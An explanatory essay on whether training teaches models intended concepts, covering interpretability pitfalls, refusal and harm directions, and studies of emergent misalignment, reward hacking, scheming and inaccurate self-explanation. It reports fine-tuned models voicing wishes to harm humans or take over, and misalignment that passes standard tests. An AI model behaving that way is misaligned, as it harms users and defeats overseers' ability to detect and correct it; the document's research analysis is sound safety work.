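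Models that learned the concepts first, without seeing the grades, did about as well as the predictor given the true answers. But this precaution does not always work. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using pictures that contained neither. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only these two scores. The true answer to both questions was always no, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. Each score is a degree of confidence, so it depends on how closely a picture resembles a 4 or a 5, and this resemblance is evidence of which other digit the picture shows.

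Comparing a model's concept scores with the true values of the same concepts can show whether the scores carry extra information, usually called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training a simple classifier on each and counting it as leakage if the one trained on the scores performs better.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are rarely complete. A model that has to recognise reptiles will do badly if its list omits scales, and leakage can make up for the missing concept. With suitable training, the model's answers can still improve when a person corrects its concept scores, which is some evidence that it uses them. The paper reasonably defends using such models, but it doesn't support the claim that a model decides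 only from the concepts on its list. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, and replies that an incomplete list causes this problem even without leakage.

### Right sums from wrong digits

In a neuro-symbolic model, a network identifies concepts in an input, and a human-written rule computes the answer from them. The training data often label only the answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies "reasoning shortcuts", in which the network reaches the best possible training score with the wrong concepts.

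Suppose a network sees pairs of handwritten digits, and training tells it only their sums. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) writes a case with four kinds of pair as equations, where c₀ is the value that the network gives to a picture of 0, and so on:

c₀ + c₆ = 6

c₄ + c₆ = 10

c₂ + c₈ = 10

c₄ + c₈ = 12

There are five unknown values and only four equations. If the network gives 0 the value t, the equations require c₂ = 2 + t, c₄ = 4 + t, c₆ = 6 − t and c₈ = 8 − t. The correct reading has t = 0, but every whole number from 1 to 5 also gives values that are single digits. This is the reading with t = 5:

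| Digit in the picture | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value the network gives it | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The network misreads every digit but still gets every training sum right. For example, it reads 4 and 8 as 9 and 3, which also add up to 12. A new pair such as 0 and 2 exposes the error, because the network would read them as 5 and 7 and answer 12 instead of 2.

Trained networks do learn solutions like this. Marconato and colleagues used 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, half with two even digits and half with two odd ones. One method scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits, measured by F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

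They also give a hypothetical example of the danger. A self-driving car has to stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its network labeled pedestrians as red lights, the car would still stop correctly every time. But if developers then reused the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would ignore pedestrians too.

More training data helps only if it rules out wrong readings of the digits that still give the right sums. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) describes digit addition with all 100 pairs as provably free of shortcuts. Yet Marconato and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs and found shortcuts in 83% to 100% of the successful ones, depending on the method. The two results are compatible because the proof assumes that each digit always gets the same value.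 A network that processes both pictures together could break this assumption, for example by reading every pair that sums to 10 as 8 and 2 (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, 2026). The shortcuts disappeared when Marconato and colleagues made their networks read each picture separately, so that two 3s labelled 6, for example, left only one possible value for a 3.

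A second task can also supply the missing constraints. In another test with only a few pairs, all three methods scored about zero on the digits when trained on sums alone, and above 98 when trained on sums and products together.

For some tasks, final answers alone cannot identify the intended concepts, however many there are. Galván-López and colleagues trained networks to judge whether small Sudoku boards were valid. Swapping every 1 with every 3 never changes whether a board is valid, so the judgements cannot show which digit is which. An earlier method judged 76% of boards correctly but identified only 32% of the digits. A new method, which used one labelled picture of each digit, identified 99% of the digits and judged 90% of boards correctly, though it also differed from the earlier method in other ways.

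A model can also learn better concepts while giving slightly worse answers. When Marconato and colleagues supplied concept labels in training, a model's concept score on real driving scenes rose from 39 to 61, but its score for choosing the right action fell from 71 to 68. Developers who compared only the action scores would have kept the version with the worse concepts.

### Searching for what a model takes to be true

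*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a way to find truth inside a language model without any labels. For each question, the method records the model's activity once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then looks for a probe that turns each recording into a probability, p₁ for "yes" and p₂ for "no", with as little of this loss as possible:

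[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + [the smaller of p₁ and p₂]²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second part is zero when either probability is zero, which rules out a probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The justification is that truth has this structure and few other things in the network do.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of the questions has this structure. For example, a probe could give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 whenever a question mentions an animal, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. The probe would have zero loss, although its outputs would have nothing to do with truth.

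They then tried the method on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. It worked well on the ordinary reviews. But when they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt, the probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many identified the added word perfectly. Two simpler unsupervised methods failed in the same way. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes learned her opinion. In a third test, the prompt only described Alice's general attitude to companies, and almost half the probes still learned what she would say about them.

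The Alice case is more worrying because a probe that tracks someone's opinion is hard to tell from one that tracks the truth if that person is usually right. Plots of the model's activity suggest that it represented both the review's sentiment and the added word, with the word more prominent, so the experiments don't show that the model lacked the correct answer. But success on ordinary examples was poor evidence that the method had found truth, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend checking any such method with distractions of this kind.

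### Predicting orbits without using gravity

Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a network that predicts orbits also moves from describing orbits to the force behind them. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

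Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on examples of the gravitational force, reasoning that a network that already used Newton's law should extend it easily to new cases. They did not rely on a probe because several descriptions of the world may be readable from a network, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. They then searched for the formula that best fitted the fine-tuned network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, three of which did not include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the predictor had the true masses, positions and velocities.

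*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) objects that fine-tuning overwrites the internal model it is supposed to measure. When an orbit-predicting network was left unchanged, a probe recovered a force that weakens with the square of the distance. This is a fair objection to concluding that such networks contain no information about gravity, but it doesn't show that they use that information.

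Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that how well a network represents a physical concept depends on how many past positions it is given. They trained transformers on simplified orbits and used linear probes to test for two concepts: the ellipse, as in Kepler's description, and the force, as in Newton's. With 100 past positions, the probes recovered the measurements of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. The network given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately, so developers who wanted Newton's law and chose the best predictor would have picked the wrong network. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on either representation, so their results don't show whether the networks use these representations to predict orbits.

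### Arithmetic and refusal in language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic trace how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths, one of which estimates the sum while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

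The model may not be lying, since it has read many human explanations of addition and nothing in training requires its explanation to match its calculation. But the mismatch makes a model's account of its own reasoning weak evidence for a representation claim. The tracing method has limits too, and its developers said it gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

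Refusal matters more for safety. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and may hope that the models learn to recognise harm and refuse because of it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. Deleting it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One could naturally call this direction the model's representation of harm.

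In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified a second direction, separate from the refusal direction, that tracks whether the model treats a request as harmful. Strengthening it made models judge harmless requests as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction made them refuse, but mostly did not change their judgement of harm. Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) weakened the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. So these models had learned something like the intended concept, but their refusals did not reliably depend on it. A behavioural test that counted only refusals could not have distinguished recognising harm from refusing.

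### A board that nobody showed the network

Researchers have also looked for an intended concept and found it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board and flip each other's. They gave the network only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and it could in principle have relied on patterns in those lists.

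The probes could predict the state of each square from the network's activity, with an error rate of less than 2% in the best layer. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activity so that the probe's output showed a different colour on one square. The network then predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board. It did so even for boards that no legal game can produce, which it cannot have memorised.

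The first experiments needed complicated probes because linear ones did badly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work very well if the labels are "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white", because the network represents the board from the point of view of whoever is about to move. The earlier linear probes failed because the researchers were looking for a slightly different concept from the one the network had learned.

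Vafa and colleagues are more sceptical about Othello. They fine-tuned several kinds of network on new questions about the board and found that the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had wrong squares but the right set of legal moves. This limits the earlier finding without overturning it, because Li's interventions still show that a network used its representation of the board to predict moves. Vafa's tests concern whether networks rely on the board when they learn something new, which is closer to what developers need to know if they expect a concept to carry over to other tasks.

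### Two ways to add on a clock

The most complete match concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer that had learned to do this on a clock with 113 hours. They worked out its algorithm. The network represents each number a as an angle wa around a circle, using the angle's cosine and sine. It then combines the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry, such as:

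cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine is largest when c is the correct sum, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The network does this on a few circles at once, each with its own w, and adds the scores.

Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the network's weights as well as its activity. The network still performed well when they removed nearly everything except the parts the algorithm needs, but its performance collapsed when they removed those parts. Few other studies account for a whole network this way. It was possible here because the network was tiny and the task had an exact definition.

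Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. These networks take the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle and use its direction from the centre to find the sum, instead of adding the two angles by multiplying cosines and sines. The method is weak when the numbers are nearly opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre, but the network can make up for this by using several circles. Changes to the architecture, including how the network combines its two inputs, affected which algorithm it learned.

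Both algorithms do modular addition correctly, so both networks learned the intended concept in the sense that matters to most users. But even a thorough explanation of how the first network works would be wrong for some of the others.

### How inspection misleads

A powerful probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and trained probes to predict it from a language model's activity. The labels meant nothing, so the model could not have represented them. A probe with its own hidden layer still predicted about 93% of them correctly, compared with about 97% of real grammatical categories. A linear probe did equally well on the grammatical categories but predicted only about 71% of the random labels correctly. The control is to report both figures, since only the difference between them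 is much evidence about the network.

A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing, because information in the input can pass through it. In the Othello experiment, a probe on an untrained copy of the network read about three quarters of the squares correctly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) also found that sparse features from randomly initialised language models could get interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models. Researchers should therefore take the same measurement on an untrained network and base their claim on the trained network's improvement over it.

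Interventions can also mislead in a less obvious way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a toy network that copies its input x to its output. Its three internal units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit changes with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

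Suppose a researcher suspects that the first two units together represent the input. With an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. The researcher takes the direction in which the first two units rise together, and replaces the activity along it in the first case with the activity from the second. The units become (3, 2, 1). The output, which is twice the second unit plus the third, becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as the researcher predicted. But the intervention worked by switching on the second unit, which the network normally leaves at zero. Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in real language models. As a control, the researcher can drop the part of the direction that cannot affect the output, here the first unit, and repeat the experiment. This leaves only the second unit, which is zero for both inputs, so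 the effect vanishes.

Finally, more than one circuit may explain the same behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks and found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted a single circuit. Finding one circuit that works therefore does not show that it is the right one. To choose between candidate circuits, a researcher can use something like a conflict test, finding an intervention for which they predict different outputs and trying it on the full network.

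### When the better network contains less

A network that performs better does not always have a richer representation of its subject. Umar and Laio (2026) found a counterexample in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*. They trained two small networks on the same artificial data, in which the right answer was a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. One network could compute only weighted sums, while the other, a ReLU network, could also represent more complicated relationships.

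Umar and Laio compared the two networks' internal representations by measuring how well the closeness of examples in one network predicted their closeness in the other. By this measure, the ReLU network's representation was more informative, but the simpler network made smaller errors on new data at nearly every training set size.

The simpler network had the right form for the task, which needed only one number from each input, so information beyond that number could not improve its answers. *When Does Less Information Pay?* shows the same thing by comparing every way of grouping its four states. In 57 of 243 comparisons, the representation with more information about the world had the same amount of information about the right answer or less. Umar and Laio's result comes from small networks and artificial data, and they measured information about another network rather than about any human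 concept. The result still shows that a high score does not guarantee a rich representation, and that a richer representation is not always what a developer should want.

### What inspection can settle

Inspection can settle whether a small network represents a concept that has an exact definition. In larger models, inspection is better at refuting specific claims than at confirming general ones. One well-controlled intervention is enough to show that refusing a request and judging it harmful are separate in a given model. To confirm that a model uses the concept of honesty, researchers would have to rule out every similar concept that could produce the same results. That requires examples on which the concepts differ, and researchers can't label such examples when they involve questions nobody can check.

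A failed search is also weak evidence that a concept is absent. For example, the linear probes for black and white discs failed on a network that represented the board very well. Even a complete account of how a model represents and uses honesty on the inputs studied would not establish a generalisation claim or a motivation claim.

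## Can anyone predict which concept a training run will produce?

Developers have to train a model before conflict tests or inspection can show what it has learned. If they could predict the result from the training data and the starting model, they could reject a bad plan before training. A method with a record of correct predictions would justify their claims about what training teaches better than most proposals do. Prediction became an urgent problem in 2025, when researchers discovered by accident that a narrow kind of fine-tuning had very broad effects.

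### From insecure code to general misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers to programming requests that contained security vulnerabilities. The models predictably learned to write insecure code, but *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes such models as expressing desires to harm humans or take over the world, which have no apparent connection with insecure code.

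Two controls help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the data presented as educational did not produce it either, so the vulnerabilities alone cannot explain the result.

How often the effect appears depends heavily on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, which became more misaligned on all six of the paper's benchmarks. Of 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, only two became consistently more misaligned, and both were very large. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment scores fell in all four models it fine-tuned on insecure code, but these were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models from Alibaba. Even where the effect appears, the rate can be low. In *Emergent Misalignment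 Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on bad medical advice, and it gave coherent, misaligned answers to Betley's original test questions 4.48% of the time.

Further training can make the problem harder to detect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model then passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment. A system prompt about coding, which resembled the original training data, made misaligned answers ten times as common, though they were still only 0.41% of the total.

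In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a similar spread from reward hacking. This made the problem more worrying for developers, because a model can learn reward hacking in ordinary reinforcement learning if the grader has flaws, without anyone writing bad examples. The spread need not reach every setting. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, mentions an Anthropic model that hacked rewards in coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

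### Which objects will a maze agent pursue?

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) chose a setting simple enough to test predictions on hundreds of agents. Each agent saw a picture of a maze and moved one square at a time. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other move. The goal was one of 12 possible objects, each black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring.

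Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 objects. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one for each of the eight red and black objects. That produced 96 more agents, so the first analysis covered 108.

To test the agents, the researchers put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts. They added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. These agents had only ever seen one object at a time, so nothing in their training favoured consistent preferences. An agent might have chosen red over blue, blue over green and green over red.

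To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score, as chess federations do with players, and assumed that the scores determine the agent's choices:

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. They fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the data, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about half for guessing.

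This figure shows that the trained agents had fairly stable preferences that someone could try to predict. It does not measure how well anyone can predict the result of training, because the scores came from watching the agents choose after they were trained.

The preferences also followed patterns. Shape usually mattered more than colour, so an agent trained on a red cross would tend to choose a blue cross over a red ring. This preference for shape is not a general rule about networks, since the image classifiers studied by Geirhos and colleagues mostly favoured texture over shape. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned less about the new feature.

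### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young's forecasting method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers, one for each colour and one for each shape, instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Each of these features also has a saliency, which represents how readily the network learns to value that feature. To calculate an object's value to the agent, the method multiplies the number for each of the object's features by that feature's saliency and adds the results. Simulated training raises the numbers for the goal's colour and shape, in proportion to their saliency, until the goal's value reaches a fixed level.

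Suppose that shapes have a saliency of 2 and colours 1, that the number for each shape and colour starts at zero, and that training stops when the goal's value is 5. (These figures are invented, and the example leaves out some details of the method.) Training on a red cross raises the number for "cross" to 2 and the number for "red" to 1. The shape then contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the value, and the colour 1 × 1 = 1. A blue cross therefore has a value of 4 and a red ring a value of 1, so an agent choosing between them should go to the cross about 95% of the time. The two-weight model came to favour its larger feature in the same way.

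Now suppose the same agent trains on a red plus. The agent already values the red plus at 1 because it has learned to like red, so training has to add only 4. The table shows how much each feature contributes to an object's value after different kinds of training.

| Training | Cross | Plus | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red plus only | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

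The cross keeps its full value through the second stage because nothing in that stage lowers it. Red becomes more valuable, and the plus ends up with less value than it would have had without the first stage. The simulated agent prefers a red cross, worth 5.8, to the red plus it was most recently rewarded for reaching, worth 5.

In the full method, training on one feature can also change the value of another, because the real agents sometimes confused features. The method has 57 adjustable settings, which Brown and Young fitted to the choices of 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. In another test, they fitted the settings only to agents with a single stage of training, and the method still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than any of the alternatives they tried. One alternative used only the last goal and did worse,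 so the earlier training mattered. Another used both goals but not their order, and it did almost as well as the full method.

These are forecasts, since the method needs only a description of an agent's training to predict its choices. But Brown and Young built the mazes, so they knew that colour and shape were the features to include. Someone making a similar forecast for the CoinRun agent would first have to think of "go right" as a possible goal. The method's settings also have to come from experiments on similar agents, and these agents all had the same architecture and were trained with the same algorithm. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals.

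### Side effects of training for a trait

Hunter and colleagues studied 24 traits in language models, including cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness. They tried to increase one trait at a time by four methods: a system prompt that told the model to show the trait, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question.

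Hunter and colleagues call a change in a trait other than the target "spillover". Spillover was typically about a quarter as large as the change in the target. They used rank correlation to compare several ways of forecasting the spillover from fine-tuning. The correlation is 1 if a forecast puts all the effects in the right order and near 0 if it is no better than chance.

| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with the actual spillover |
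|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on the other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's predictions | About 0.35 |
| The effect of fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The models' predictions about themselves | 0.24 |

The most accurate forecast required first running the same training on another model. Using a system prompt is more convenient, because developers can try one in minutes without training anything. Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, could read the definitions of the traits and the test questions but not the results. It had to make one set of forecasts for all three models, which put it at some disadvantage, but its low score still suggests that careful reasoning about a dataset is currently a poor substitute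 for a trial run.

The forecast based on other traits did well because much of the spillover had little to do with the target. Fine-tuning tended to move Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base version, as if almost any new training partly undid its assistant training.

This complicates the finding that demonstrations of cooperation make models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Across the three models, compliance rose by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on a transformed scale. The same training also made the models more punitive and less caring towards users, the opposite of what we would expect from human psychology. But fine-tuning on other traits also raised Qwen3.5-9B's compliance, by an average of 0.56, while neutral data raised it by only 0.15. Demonstrations of cooperation may therefore have had a harmful effect of their own, but part of the change probably came from fine-tuning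 on traits in general.

Other combinations were also hard to foresee. Training models to claim sentience increased self-preservation by 1.10, and training them to reason in terms of virtue ethics increased spitefulness by 0.56. Spillover also depended on the training method. When reinforcement learning and fine-tuning targeted the same traits, the correlation between their spillovers was only 0.42. A developer who knows how demonstrations of honesty affect a model therefore cannot assume that rewarding honesty would have the same side effects.

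### Where misbehaviour will spread

Li and colleagues could predict fairly well which questions would bring out bad behaviour after a model was fine-tuned on bad data, using the model's internal activity from before the fine-tuning. They averaged the original model's activity on the training prompts and measured how far its activity on each of 822 test prompts was from that average. They then fine-tuned the model on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and another model scored its answers for harmfulness.

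The closer a test prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the harmful fine-tuning. The correlation would probably be weaker in a real forecast, because Li and colleagues reported the layer of each network that gave the best correlation. Nobody would know that layer in advance, although many other layers also worked. They also averaged the scores of prompts at similar distances, which hides much of the variation between individual answers.

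Another limit is that distance did not predict the effects of small changes to a prompt. Adding a random word fragment to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answer was. A more elaborate measure, fitted to the fine-tuned model's answers to other questions, predicted these changes moderately well, but developers can use it only after they have trained the model.

The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Advice produced much more misalignment than code, and changing the format made an average difference of 52.5%. A developer who described these datasets only by their content could not explain the difference.

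Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, look for a relationship between how often a model misbehaves on the topic it trained on and how often it does so elsewhere. They fine-tuned five models with between 7 billion and 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, and varied settings such as the amount of data and the size of the training steps. For each pair of topics, the two rates followed approximately the same line:

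probit(rate on the new topic) = α + β × probit(rate on the training topic)

The probit converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Suppose α is −1 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of the medical questions would then give them to 16% of the questions on the new topic. If the rate on medical questions rose to 84%, the rate on the new topic would rise to 34%.

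Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the rates for the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice, but some models were clear exceptions. On one pair of topics, for example, the slope β was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the others.

The line is useful for deciding how to train a model. Changing most of the training settings tested moved models along it, so reducing the spread of unsafe advice also made the model learn less of the behaviour in training. Training only the last three layers changed the line itself. For medical advice and do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37 when only the last three layers were trained and 0.63 when only the first three were. This choice made no difference to flattery, which spread almost completely to new topics in both cases. Developers cannot use the line to predict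 what a dataset will teach, because they need to train the model and measure its behaviour on one topic before they can predict its behaviour on another.

### Selecting a character

These forecasts mostly extrapolate from earlier measurements. A good theory of why models generalise as they do could in principle predict what happens in cases nobody has measured. Two recent theories, the persona selection model and the behavioural selection model, emphasise different causes.

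According to the persona selection model, a language model learns during pretraining how various characters behave, because it has to predict text by and about many different people. Marks and colleagues argue that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, developers should therefore ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request. A person who slips vulnerabilities into someone else's code is more likely than most to be malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person, including in conversations about other things.

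This explains some otherwise puzzling results. For example, models trained to use archaic names for birds may also state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in part of the nineteenth century, because an author who used those names would probably have believed this. Marks and colleagues cite further evidence from inside GPT-4o, where researchers found a feature that was active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The feature became more active in emergently misaligned versions of the model, and misaligned behaviour became more common when researchers strengthened it and less common when they weakened it.

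Other findings count against a strong version of the theory. If harmful fine-tuning simply turned the Assistant into an evil character, the fine-tuned model should behave like one told to act evil. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were most harmful on prompts close to their training data, while models told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern. They also looked for a single direction of misalignment in the networks' activity. Removing the direction found in a model trained on medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing instead the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised them to 15.28%, which would be surprising if both datasets had selected the same evil character.

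*To what extent is Qwen3 32B predicting its persona* tests whether a finished assistant still works by predicting what its character would say. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on documents stating that Qwen3 holds a false belief, such as that an enzyme contains magnesium instead of zinc. A model that predicts its character's answers should repeat the mistake when the system prompt identifies it as Qwen3, but not when the prompt identifies it as Claude. The model showed this pattern to a moderate extent for harmless mistakes and much less for mistakes that could hurt the user. When the documents appeared only in the prompt, it did not repeat the mistakes at all. The experimenters had thought a much stronger effect was plausible and called the result negative. Safety training may have taught the model directly to avoid false or dangerous statements, so the experiment does not rule out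 that a character explains much of its other behaviour.

Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is "directionally correct" but far from exhaustive. The traits in their experiments formed groups that partly resembled human personality, but the theory does not explain why demonstrations and rewards for the same trait had such different side effects.

### Selecting whatever earns reward

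The behavioural selection model begins with reinforcement learning and treats an AI as a collection of computations that influence its actions. It predicts that a computation will gain influence if the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a coding agent whose reward depends on the number of tests its program passes and on a score from a reward model. Some of the tests contain mistakes. An agent that aims only to write correct programs will fail those tests and lose reward, so training favours other motivations over the intended one.

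An agent could earn the highest possible reward with any of several kinds of motivation. It might aim at the reward itself, or at something closely tied to it. It might be a schemer in Carlsmith's sense. Or it might have several narrower aims, such as pleasing the reward model and passing every test, including incorrect ones. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that all of these can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour afterwards.

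So the theory is more useful for ruling out motivations that earn little reward than for choosing between those that earn a lot. That choice depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call priors, meaning everything apart from reward that makes one motivation more likely than another, including simplicity and the effects of pretraining. The two theories are partly compatible, because someone could accept both by treating characters learned in pretraining as the most important prior. In practice, they differ on how much training can change a model before reward matters more than character.

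The behavioural selection model can't easily explain emergent misalignment without appealing to pretraining. A tendency only to write insecure code would fit Betley's training data just as well as general malice, so the selection process gives no reason to expect malice, but the persona selection model does.

Results from longer reinforcement learning fit the behavioural model better. For example, Højmark and colleagues found reward-seeking in late versions of o3. The Anthropic model that hacked rewards in coding but behaved well in chat is an example of a patchwork, because one coherent character would probably carry more of its habits from one setting to the other.

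Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the behavioural model has weaknesses. Many models probably finish training without learning profitable forms of reward hacking because they never happened to try them. Mallen and Shlegeris also expect the theory to be of little help if what a model learns depends strongly on the order of its experiences. Brown and Young found evidence of this kind of dependence in maze agents, which kept preferences from their earlier training. But their forecasts were almost as good when they ignored the order of the two stages, so the problem was modest in that setting.

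Neither theory yet makes better numerical forecasts than simple comparisons with other models do. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude to base some of its forecasts on particular theories, such as the idea that networks learn the simplest feature that fits the data. None of these theories clearly improved Claude's forecasts compared with letting it reason freely.

### The same examples with a different prompt

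Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from bad examples without changing the examples themselves. With insecure code, for example, developers add an explicit request for insecure code to each training prompt. The model trains on the same vulnerable programs but does not become broadly misaligned, and it shows less of the unwanted behaviour when later used without the request. Betley's educational control had already shown a similar effect.

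Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting, and praising a child for real bullying. An insecure program suggests malice if the user wanted a safe one, but only obedience if the user asked for vulnerabilities. The persona selection model therefore predicts the result.

The behavioural selection model gives a different explanation. If the prompt forbids reward hacking but the grader rewards it, training strengthens whatever leads the model to disobey. If the prompt permits it, a model that follows instructions can earn the same reward, so training no longer discourages obedience. A third explanation, which Hunter and colleagues attribute to the method's inventors, is that requesting the bad answer already makes the model more likely to give it, so there is less pressure during training for the model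 to change in general.

All three explanations predict that inoculation will help, so its success does not favour one over the others. Experimenters could distinguish them by using prompts that make a bad answer more likely without making it more acceptable. Those prompts should protect the model less than a direct request does if the character explanation is right, and about as well if the surprise explanation is right.

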